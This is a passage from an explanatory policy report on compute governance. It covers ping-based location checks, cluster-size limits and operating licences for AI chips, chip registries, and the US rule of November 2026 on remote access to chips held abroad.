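Results from ordinary computer networks are encouraging. IAPS cites a 2022 experiment by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that located machines in Europe to within 100 km, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 computers. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. This is hard to reconcile with the 450 used for the United States alone, unless the worldwide network only had to identify the right country in most places and concentrated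 on a limited number of destinations. Europe and the United States also have unusually dense networks, so the results may not hold elsewhere. IAPS acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing, and the countries where testing is most needed include those through which smugglers send chips.

In places with fewer cables, a message between two neighbouring towns may pass through another country. If the provider in Johor sends traffic for Singapore through Kuala Lumpur, the distance each way grows to about 600 km and the minimum round trip to 6 milliseconds. The server can still exclude Hong Kong. If the provider routes the traffic through Hong Kong, the distance each way is about 5,200 km and the reply takes at least 52 milliseconds, so the server cannot exclude any location of interest, even though the chip is a short drive away. More pings won't help, because they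 all take the same detour. A landmark with a direct connection to the chip's internet provider avoids the detour, which is why IAPS prefers data centres with such connections to those that send traffic over their own private network.

The landmarks must also be trustworthy. A landmark that falsely reported a quick reply could make a chip on the other side of the world appear to be nearby. The method of Sheng and colleagues combines results from many landmarks, so it tolerates a certain share of dishonest or faulty ones, but this doesn't protect against a false report when only one landmark is in range of the chip. Landmark servers could also use attestation to prove that their own software is unaltered.

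### Chips that can't reply

Data centres usually block unexpected messages from outside, so even a willing owner has to change the firewall settings to let the chip and the landmarks communicate. Some data centres are air-gapped, normally because their work is secret or sensitive. They have no internet connection, so a chip inside one can't answer a distant server. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for these places.

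Chips can't reply before they are installed either, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. This is a serious gap, because a smuggler can redirect a shipment before the buyer switches on any machines. Until the first successful ping shows that a chip has arrived in the right country, the regulator depends on shipping records and the honesty of the people who keep them. Chips also go offline later for legitimate reasons. IAPS would require owners to report a resale or decommissioning, so that there is a record of why a chip disappeared from the network.

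Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a method that needs much less contact with the outside. Systems installed together keep checking that their neighbours are still there. These checks show only that the systems are together, not where they are. A thief who took a few machines would set off an alarm, and could avoid it only by moving the whole group. The method could suit an isolated site whose location an inspector has already confirmed. It would not expose an owner who relocated the entire data centre or never installed the machines at the declared address.

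### Satellites and mobile networks

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal note, sorts location methods into the same three groups as IAPS did in 2024: methods where the device works out and reports its own position, methods that rely on the layout of nearby networks, and methods that measure delay. IAPS gives a typical accuracy of 3 to 100 metres for satellite positioning and 50 to 500 metres for mobile-phone networks in most towns. Both are far more accurate than timing.

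People use these methods every day. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) explains that a web browser asked for its location will typically try satellite positioning, nearby Wi-Fi networks and the computer's internet address, moving on to the next when one fails. Unlike most browser users, the holder of a smuggled chip has a reason to lie about his location, and he controls both the device that reports it and the surroundings from which the device takes its readings.

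Europe's Galileo system now signs its navigation messages so that a receiver can detect forged ones, which partly solves the problem of faked satellite signals. IAPS suggests this as a supplement for data centres close to a border, where timing is weakest. The owner would have to install an antenna with a view of the sky, and the regulator would still need assurance that the antenna and the chip were in the same place, because the signature authenticates only the satellite's message and doesn't show how far the chip is from the receiver.

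Mobile networks have a similar weakness and demand more of the hardware. IAPS expects that a chip would need at least an added antenna, which rules out chips already in use, and it considers the networks' protocols too insecure to rely on. Looking up an internet address is free, but a VPN replaces the address with another, so IAPS would use address databases only to cross-check a result obtained by timing. Although timing is less precise, it is more secure against an adversary determined to cheat.

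### Video checks and inspections

A person who visits the data centre can confirm that particular chips are in the building, which a ping cannot do. A cheaper substitute is a video call in which an auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera. IAPS warns that staff could stage such a tour, or fake the video with AI, more easily than they could deceive a visitor.

Few inspectors are available to make visits, however. At a congressional hearing covered in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only 11 export control officers to carry out checks abroad. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, also reports that some companies have passed inspections by showing replica servers that didn't work, having sent the real chips elsewhere. An inspector who asked each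 machine for a fresh signed reply, instead of counting boxes, would have a good chance of detecting replicas, because they have no certified key.

### What the checks would cost

IAPS's 2024 estimate of less than $1 million over several years looks low beside more recent figures. Transformer puts the requirement at 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone. At that rate, $1 million would run ten landmarks for four years, which might be enough for a few high-risk destinations but not for worldwide coverage.

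Even the larger sum is small compared with the value of the chips. AI Frontiers mentions a consignment of more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or at most $37,500 each. At that price, the most expensive version of the landmark network would cost about as much each year as 330 chips.

In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how far location checks could improve the enforcement of export controls. They judged pings and physical inspections to be the two best methods. A companion paper compared the costs and benefits of each and found pings more cost-effective. This is plausible because, once the landmarks are running, checking another thousand chips every day costs very little, whereas every inspection needs an officer, travel and usually the cooperation of a foreign government.

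CSET concluded that a ping system combined with a small number of inspections would probably be most effective. IAPS also proposes checking timing first, then following up with a video check or a visit when something looks wrong. The 4-millisecond reply from the chip in Johor would be enough to show that it isn't in Hong Kong, without a visit. The 11 officers could focus on air-gapped sites, data centres near borders, and chips whose replies are persistently slow, and make a few unannounced visits to owners whose pings look normal.

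## How would cluster authorisation and operating licences work?

Cluster authorisation and operating licences build a limit into the chip, which a ping does not. Cluster authorisation limits how many chips can work together, and an operating licence limits how long a chip can work before its owner needs new permission.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a fixed set, in which the maker authorises each chip, before the sale, to exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. As O'Gara and colleagues describe the design, the chips then test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the high-speed links, and stop working if they find one.

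An adjustable cap limits how many chips can connect instead of listing which ones can. The chips check the cap periodically and automatically slow or drop the extra connections if a regulator lowers it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines an approved list with a cap. Chips would connect only to others on the list, and an owner would need explicit permission to build a larger network.

Chips in large clusters fail often enough that owners have to keep replacing them, which is difficult when a pod is limited to a fixed set of chips. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a pod could securely admit a replacement. A dishonest owner could try to imitate any procedure that lets an honest owner swap in a new chip.

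It is also unclear which equipment should enforce the limit. Data centres already use management software that shows the layout of the whole cluster, but the owner controls that software. Chips and network switches are harder to alter, but they have information only about the devices connected directly to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips, so that whoever hands out the keys decides how many chips can join. They expected the H100 to need extra hardware to encrypt its fast links. Blackwell now encrypts those links to protect customers' data, but using this encryption for cluster authorisation would require someone other than the customer to control the keys.

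Unlike limits on single chips, limits on groups could be evaded without breaking every chip, because a few compromised devices might be enough to pass training data between groups that are supposed to be separate. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that chips can exchange data through their host computers, though more slowly, and a limit would have to cover that route too.

### How group size changes a training run

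The time a training run takes depends on how many operations it needs (C), the number of chips (N) and the useful operations each chip performs per second (r):

T = C / (N × r)

A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report a model to the government if its training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 256 chips together perform about 10¹⁷ a second and would need about 9.8 × 10⁸ seconds, or 31 years, to complete a run of that size.

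| Chips working together | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 256 | 31 years |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 16,384 | 177 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

*Calculated with 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip and no loss of efficiency as the group grows.*

A developer with 16,384 chips in separate pods of 256 has as much computing power as one with the same number in a single cluster, but can't finish this run in any useful time unless the pods can work together. One pod can still complete a run a sixty-fourth of the size in 177 days. If better training methods make runs of that size dangerous, a regulator can lower an adjustable cap, but a pod already sold as a fixed set keeps its size.

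US officials have considered restrictions of this kind. In March 2026, the Trump administration was drafting a rule under which even shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and disabled clustering, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. One such shipment would take almost eight years to complete the run in the table, so the main danger is that buyers could pool several shipments.

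*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga) proposes a similar arrangement, written for the US export rules of early 2025. A company in one of the less trusted countries could import 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence if the chips had certified security features, but only 200 if they did not. The suggested features include fixed sets and operating licences. By the same calculation, 1,700 chips would need 4.7 years for the run and 200 would need about 40.

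### Do large runs need fast links?

Fixed sets work only if slow links prevent separate pods from training one model together. In ordinary large-scale training, the developer puts copies of the model on many groups of chips. Each copy processes different data and calculates gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The copies then exchange and average their gradients before the next step. During inference, when a finished model answers users, each copy works independently.

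Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the bandwidth needed to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and to answer users with it. At two bytes per weight, one set of training gradients is about 1.34 terabytes. A copy of the model that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs a connection of roughly 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips that only answers users needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, even if each chip handles 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.

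Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a much smaller experiment, with two computers holding two A100 GPUs each. When they trained language models of 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights, an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second passed between the computers. Text inference needed about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. They therefore chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds that limit, so a working system would need an exception for it.

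They then tried DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method designed for slow links. Each group trains alone for many steps and only occasionally averages its results with the others. With an exchange every 500 steps, training the 8-billion-weight model sent about 100 gigabytes between the computers, compared with more than 10 terabytes for the ordinary method. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the monitoring system raised an alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that training continued to progress but give no figure for any loss of efficiency, which matters because a method that saved traffic but needed twice as many steps would be much less useful to an evader.

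A cap is different from an alarm, and on its own it would do little to stop someone from training a model of this size with DiLoCo. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take 116 days to transfer, but DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours.

Larger models are harder to train this way. Even with an exchange every 500 steps, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need an average of about 540 megabytes a second under the same assumptions. If the cap held, sending one set of gradients would take more than 15 days, so a 177-day run would allow about eleven exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training perhaps 100-fold. That would stretch the 177-day run to 48 years, longer than the 31 years a single pod would need, because linking 64 pods saves time only if the slowdown is less than 64-fold.

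So the premise looks sound for very large models and the training methods tested, but results from four GPUs are weak evidence about clusters of many thousands. Better distributed training will probably weaken the premise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest benefits at first, but warns that they may quickly become less effective as distributed training improves. Developers have good commercial reasons to improve it, since they want to combine distant data centres. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to affect operating licences and location checks less than limits on cluster size.

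Much of what people do with AI doesn't need a large cluster. At DeepSeek-R1's rate of up to 10,000 tokens a second per chip, a pod of 256 chips could generate about 2.5 million tokens a second, enough to serve a very large number of users or run many automated agents. Developers can also adapt an existing model by changing a small fraction of its weights, which produces far less traffic. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is mostly inference, with a smaller amount of conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limits would stop this kind of training. A cap on cluster size does little to stop someone who copies a capable model and uses it for cyberattacks, whereas an operating licence applies to the chip whatever the task.

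### How a chip would use up a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed account of operating licences. The design needs three security features. Firmware verification prevents the owner from removing the licence check, and rollback protection prevents a return to older firmware that lacks the check. Secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off gives the chip a lasting record of its identity and the licences it has used.

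1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of the chips, by email or through a website. The regulator may also ask where the chips are and what they are for.

2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file for each chip, signed with the regulator's secret key. The file contains the chip's identity number, a number for the licence itself and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.

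3. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and then looks for a licence. It accepts one only if the identity number matches, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure and the signature is valid. To check the signature, it uses the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

4. The chip records the licence number, so the owner can't use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.

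5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more computing.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last just under a week. If an inspector found some chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them, and the chips would stop working once their existing licences ran out.

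This process is known in the literature as "offline" licensing because it needs no connection between the chip and the regulator. Someone can carry the licence files into an air-gapped data centre that no landmark server can reach. But unless the regulator has another way to check where the chips are, it relies on what the owner reports. A smuggler who applies in the name of a plausible shell company may therefore receive valid licences.

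The secure memory may be the tightest constraint. Petrie would record used licences in fuses that nobody can reset, and he guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit and 100 are free, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. For the bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, which would also let a stolen chip run for longer. In the simplest version, the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so frequent restarts would use up the bits faster.

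In Petrie's alternative, the chip requests permission each time it starts. The request contains a random number, so an old reply won't work, and the chip needs no record of past licences. But the regulator then has to be available at every restart.

Some companies already sell operating licences for hardware (CNAS, 2024). O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock certain chip functions. These products show that licensing can work for customers who have a contract and a warranty to protect, but a smuggler has neither and will try harder to defeat the check.

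### How soon, and how secure?

Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. In the best case, chipmakers could deliver the firmware to both new and existing chips within a year, while a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. He made these estimates without access to the chips' internal designs. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three security features, but they don't specify how much secure memory is free.

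Burga is more cautious. His draft rule would start certifying location checks after 60 days but licences and limits on connections only after ten months, and he warns that some mechanisms may need years of research. Somebody also has to persuade the owners of chips already sold to install the firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty or of easier future purchases. An owner who isn't persuaded by any of these can keep the old firmware and run the chip without a licence.

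Petrie acknowledges that without changes to the hardware, his design is vulnerable to physical attacks on the meter or on the function that halts the chip. He thinks such attacks could require expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Comparing several meters would make tampering harder, and tamper-evident parts would help inspectors detect it. Firmware limits on GPUs have a poor record. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some cards in 2021, and miners eventually found ways around the restrictions. Petrie's licence is probably simpler to build because it doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of work, but this doesn't protect the meter from tampering.

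Petrie and Burga disagree about what this level of security should permit. Petrie suggests that licensing might let makers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, possibly including some in China. Burga would ease exports only to allied and neutral countries, because a determined state might break the mechanism. Burga's caution is more convincing, given the weakness Petrie acknowledges. A reseller who needs to unlock 1,000 chips cheaply may give up, but a government can spend far more and then share a working method with many laboratories.

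### What can go wrong for honest owners

An enforcing mechanism can hurt people who follow the rules. If the regulator's licensing service breaks down, chips stop once their stored licences run out. Owners could store more licences to get through longer outages, but a chip with a month of licences in reserve can also run for a month after someone steals it. Petrie would limit hoarding by requiring owners to show, through attestation, that they had used their old licences before they received more.

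Even rare mistakes add up in a large cluster. Suppose that one renewal in 100,000 fails by mistake and that each chip renews weekly. A cluster of 16,384 chips would have about four such failures during a 177-day training run. Because the chips depend on one another's results at each step, one chip that stops can hold up all the others until the operator replaces it or works around it.

Slowing a chip would do less damage than stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that restrict only one function, such as transfers to memory, and meters that count something other than clock cycles. A meter on the traffic between chips could limit distributed training while leaving most inference alone, which would combine the licence with a form of cluster authorisation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many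 threats and disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that reduces a chip's performance by degrees.

Whoever issues the licences gains a great deal of power. Petrie counts it as an advantage that regulators could withhold licences widely in an emergency, for example if a developer discovered a dangerous capability. A government could also withhold them to pressure a foreign country whose hospitals and banks depended on the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that centralised control could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. Petrie would let chip makers distribute the licence files but not decide who receives them, because they have a conflict of interest. He also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, so that no single regulator could issue or block a licence.

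Requiring several signatures would also reduce the damage from a stolen key. A thief who extracts the secret key from one chip can impersonate only that chip, but a thief with the regulator's signing key could write licences for every chip in the system. The regulator could switch to a new key, but because the matching public key is in the firmware, every chip would need an update, and an owner using forged licences would have no reason to install it. The maker's firmware-signing key is at least as valuable, since anyone who had it could approve firmware with no licence check. Petrie notes that an attacker might not have to steal that key if they could persuade an employee of the maker to add a back door.

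### Foster's proposal for mandatory licences

Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He announced the plan in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. His bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, which, as Infobae notes, would let officials locate chips but not disable those that smugglers had diverted.

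Foster has not yet published the text of his bill. According to the reports, each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. That could mean before it starts work at all, which would resemble Petrie's design, or before it joins other chips, which would be closer to cluster authorisation. The bill would also have to specify who issues the licences and whether the duty covers chips already sold. When Foster was preparing a bill on location checks in 2025, Reuters reported that he intended to give the Department of Commerce six months to write the regulations. If the schedule were similar and the firmware took a year, which is Petrie's best case, mandatory licences would be unlikely to take effect before the second half of 2028.

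## What can the three mechanisms verify together, and what can they not see?

With all three mechanisms, a regulator could learn a chip's identity, its firmware, its rough location and the size of the cluster it can join. Export rules also depend on who owns the chip, who uses it and for what. IAPS divides export checks into checks on location, user and use, and timing a chip's reply helps only with location. To check the user and the use, IAPS turns to paperwork, such as company filings that show who owns the buyer, or public records that show whether a declared use fits the buyer's usual business.

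| Claim to check | Which mechanism supports it | How strongly | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | Attestation | Strongly, if the key is still inside the chip | The maker's certificates and its list of revoked keys |
| Which firmware is it running? | Attestation | Strongly for the chip's own firmware, not for the owner's software | Reference values and a rule against old releases |
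| Which region is it in? | Delay-based location verification, with attestation | Strongly for ruling out distant countries, weakly near a border | A landmark server in range, and visits to offline sites |
| How large a group can it join? | Cluster authorisation | Fairly well for very large models, less well for small ones | Limits on slower links, and keys that the customer doesn't control |
| Who owns it? | None, though attestation gives an identifier to look up | Only as well as the records allow | A chip registry, ownership checks and reports of resales |
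| Who is using it? | None | Not at all | Customer checks by the data centre |
| What is it working on? | None, though cluster authorisation limits the size of the job | Weakly | Usage meters, training records or access for auditors |
| How many unregistered chips exist? | None | Not at all | Production and sales records, power and heat data, and inspections |

### From single replies to a whole fleet

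A registry combines replies from individual chips into an account of a whole fleet. It can show, for example, that 940 of the 1,000 chips sold to a company in Johor have replied this week. Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check a plant's books against the material on site. The registry has to track each chip from the factory to its destruction, because an unrecorded resale or scrapping looks the same as a diversion.

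The same bookkeeping gives an estimate of how many chips are missing from the registry:

unregistered = made − still in stock − destroyed − registered to an owner

Suppose the makers have produced 1,000,000 chips, of which 30,000 are in warehouses, 20,000 have gone for scrap and 900,000 have registered owners. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. An error of 1 per cent in the production count would change that figure by 10,000, so the estimate is only useful if the factory records are very accurate.

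To get those records, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would require every manufacturer of high-performance AI chips to report its volumes and destinations to an international body, which would carry out surprise audits. Ansari thinks this is more practical for AI chips than for most goods, because fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced types of chip in 2023. He expects registries to be feasible in the near term and says governments can already analyse trade data.

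Someone would have to trace the chips sold before a registry exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, proposes collecting several years of sales records from makers and distributors. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and run them in an unmonitored building.

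The calculation gives the number of missing chips but not their locations. Inspectors can find an undeclared site through the power that large groups of AI chips use and the distinctive heat they give off. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures, and would have good reason to visit a site that declares 1,000 GPUs but uses enough power for 5,000.

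None of this covers a manufacturer that refuses to report. China makes its own AI chips, and smugglers' sales go unreported. In April 2026, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total computing power by two independent methods, both of which gave the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. It describes the estimate as accurate only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and chips rented abroad.

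### What silence means

Among registered chips, the ones that reply from a permitted region drop out of the search. An illustrative example shows how much this helps. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips. Smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them, and none of those replies. Of the other 98,000, 3 per cent are silent for innocent reasons, such as a network fault or a late installation. That makes 2,940 innocent silent chips and 4,940 silent chips in all, so the probability that a silent chip is a diverted one is:

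2,000 / (2,000 + 2,940) ≈ 40 per cent

Before the check, an inspector who picked a registered chip at random had a 2 per cent chance of finding a diverted one. Picking from the silent chips raises this to 40 per cent, so the same number of visits should find about 20 times as many diversions. But a regulator who treated silence as proof of diversion would be wrong about 60 per cent of the silent chips.

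The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 1 per cent of the honest chips were silent, 67 per cent of the silent chips would be diverted ones. If 10 per cent were silent, the figure would fall to 17 per cent. A regulator can rule out some of the silent honest chips by asking owners to report planned outages, or by waiting. If half of the silent honest chips came back each week, only 184 would still be silent after four weeks. Diverted chips would then make up 92 per cent of the silent ones, but the smuggler would have had another month to use them.

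Grouping the silent chips by customer can help much sooner. Suppose 100 customers have 1,000 chips each, and all 2,000 diverted chips were sold to two shell companies. If innocent faults occur at random, an honest customer will have about 30 silent chips, and very rarely more than 50, while each shell company will have 1,000 silent chips. Two visits could establish that all the diverted chips are missing, but not where they went.

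But innocent silences also come in groups, because one firewall setting can silence a whole building. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,940 innocent silent chips belong to two honest customers, one with an air-gapped site and one whose data centre isn't finished. The regulator now sees four completely silent customers, two of them honest. A silent chip in this group has a 50 per cent chance of being diverted, only slightly higher than the 40 per cent for silent chips overall. Grouping helps more by giving the regulator four customers to investigate instead of 4,940 separate chips, and the honest customers can invite an inspector in.

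A smuggler could try to hide by taking 20 chips from each of the 100 customers. Every customer would then have about 49 silent chips, so none would stand out, and the regulator might think 49 was normal. But this would require thefts or accomplices at 100 companies, which is far harder than setting up two shell companies. If the chips all passed through one distributor, grouping them by distributor could still reveal the pattern.

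### The remote user

A chip can pass all of these checks while being used by a company that export rules forbid from buying it, because the company can rent computing power over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes this case and a larger one, a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

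If someone had pinged INF Tech's rented chips, the replies would have been consistent with their actual location, Indonesia. Attestation could have confirmed that the chips were genuine and ran approved firmware. More accurate timing wouldn't have shown where the renter was, because a ping measures only the distance to the chip.

Rentals of this kind are a large part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they provided about a fifth of the country's AI computing power in November 2026. It puts their share of clusters suitable for training the most advanced models at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to reach 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year. The two estimates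 are close, but ChinaTalk's figure in April was more than a third, so neither deserves much confidence.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In May 2026 Tan described these rentals as "perfectly legal". But on 16 November the Department of Commerce announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment, and it came into force on 19 November. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

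The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the seller knows is giving restricted companies more than a certain amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which the Bureau calculates from a chip's peak speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s.

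This is a low threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for large training runs, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore also covers customers who only run finished models at large scale. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, it was renting about seven times the permitted amount.

The Bureau adds together sites that share resources as one system, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the threshold. An operator also can't import chips for a permitted purpose and later rent them to a restricted company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau treats that change of use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

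Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when a permitted customer uses rented chips to train or supply models for a restricted one. A data centre may therefore need to find out what its customers sell and to whom.

The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. Tan warned before the rule appeared that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this, but for now a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Johor could rent them in Virginia.

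The Bureau's legal authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have explicitly given it the power to regulate this, but Congress has not passed the bill. The Bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Operators who relied on the earlier advice are likely to dispute this.

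### What customer checks add

The rule depends on what people know about their customers, and it requires them to look into their customers' customers too. A chip seller has to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including checks on whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

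This presumption is harsher than anything a regulator could reasonably infer from a chip that does not respond, but it is easier to justify. A chip may stop responding because a cable has failed, whereas a company that declines to identify its customers usually does so deliberately. The consequence is also only a delayed sale, which harms an honest data centre much less than an accusation of smuggling would.

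Customer checks and chip checks support each other. A list of approved customers is little use if the chips have left the building, and a location check can show that they are still in the right region. The list identifies the customers, which a location check can't do. Some data centres may soon face both kinds of check. Nvidia said on 1 December that it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to the Indian news agency IANS.

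Customer checks still provide much weaker evidence than a signature or a physical limit on distance. A renter can hide its owners behind a shell company or disguise its internet address with a VPN. Tan adds that a renter can spread its work over several unconnected clusters so that no single provider sees the total. IAPS considers ownership screening effective before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring, and a data centre can take on new tenants at any time after the chips arrive.

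A limit on the share of restricted customers would still let a large operator rent them many chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had told data centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the Bureau's new threshold.

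ChinaTalk's model gives some idea of how much the quality of these checks matters. In the model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops puts China's computing supply for advanced models a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. About half of the uncertainty in the model's results comes from how much the rule will stop.

### Checking the work itself

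One exception in the rule depends on what the chips are doing. A data centre doesn't need a licence if it provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to the Bureau. WilmerHale explains that the system must be used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and that a system designed to generate new content doesn't qualify.

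ChinaTalk considers this exception one of the main ways the rule could fail. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres for Chinese tenants in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such a company needs recommender systems and also trains language models. The regulator can't learn from attestation which of the two a chip is being used for. Cloud providers are technically able to check, but Tan notes that they generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy.

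Researchers have proposed several ways to check workloads without revealing a company's secrets. One is usage metering, which would count the operations a chip performs. In a version that Ansari describes, a "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all its instructions and data transfers. Adding up the counts from many chips would show how much computing an owner had done. But all the data would have to pass through the extra processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip. If someone defeated that processor, the metering would fail.

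Even an accurate meter would not show how the operations were divided between projects. A developer could describe one training run of 10²⁶ operations as ten runs of 10²⁵, each below a reporting threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies the same weakness in a simple register of workloads, where the data centre records only the model, the project, the size of the job and whether it was training or inference. An inspector probably could not detect a false entry without rerunning the work. Detailed training records, like the transcripts in Shavit's scheme, are harder to fake but require much more access to the developer's code and data.

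*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using measurements taken outside the chip to look for signs of hidden work. Sensors would record the chip's power use, and logs would show its traffic with other chips. If a declared job should take 40 days on a cluster but the owner reports 60, a third of the cluster's time is unexplained. The cause might be innocent, such as faulty equipment or inefficient code, so the inspector would need a reliable estimate of how fast the job should have run.

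These methods are much further from use than pings or attestation. O'Gara and colleagues held a workshop on them in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, which produced a list of open research questions. In an experiment on four GPUs, Sarbakysh and Moskvin did manage to tell ordinary training from answering users by looking at network traffic. That distinction would not be enough to enforce the Bureau's exception, because recommender systems need training too, and heavy traffic between a tenant's chips could come from a permitted system or a forbidden one.

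## Who is required to use them now, and who objects?

As of early December 2026, no American law requires location verification for AI chips, although Congress is close to passing one. The broadest requirement so far comes from Nvidia, which announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs.

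### What Fleet Intelligence does

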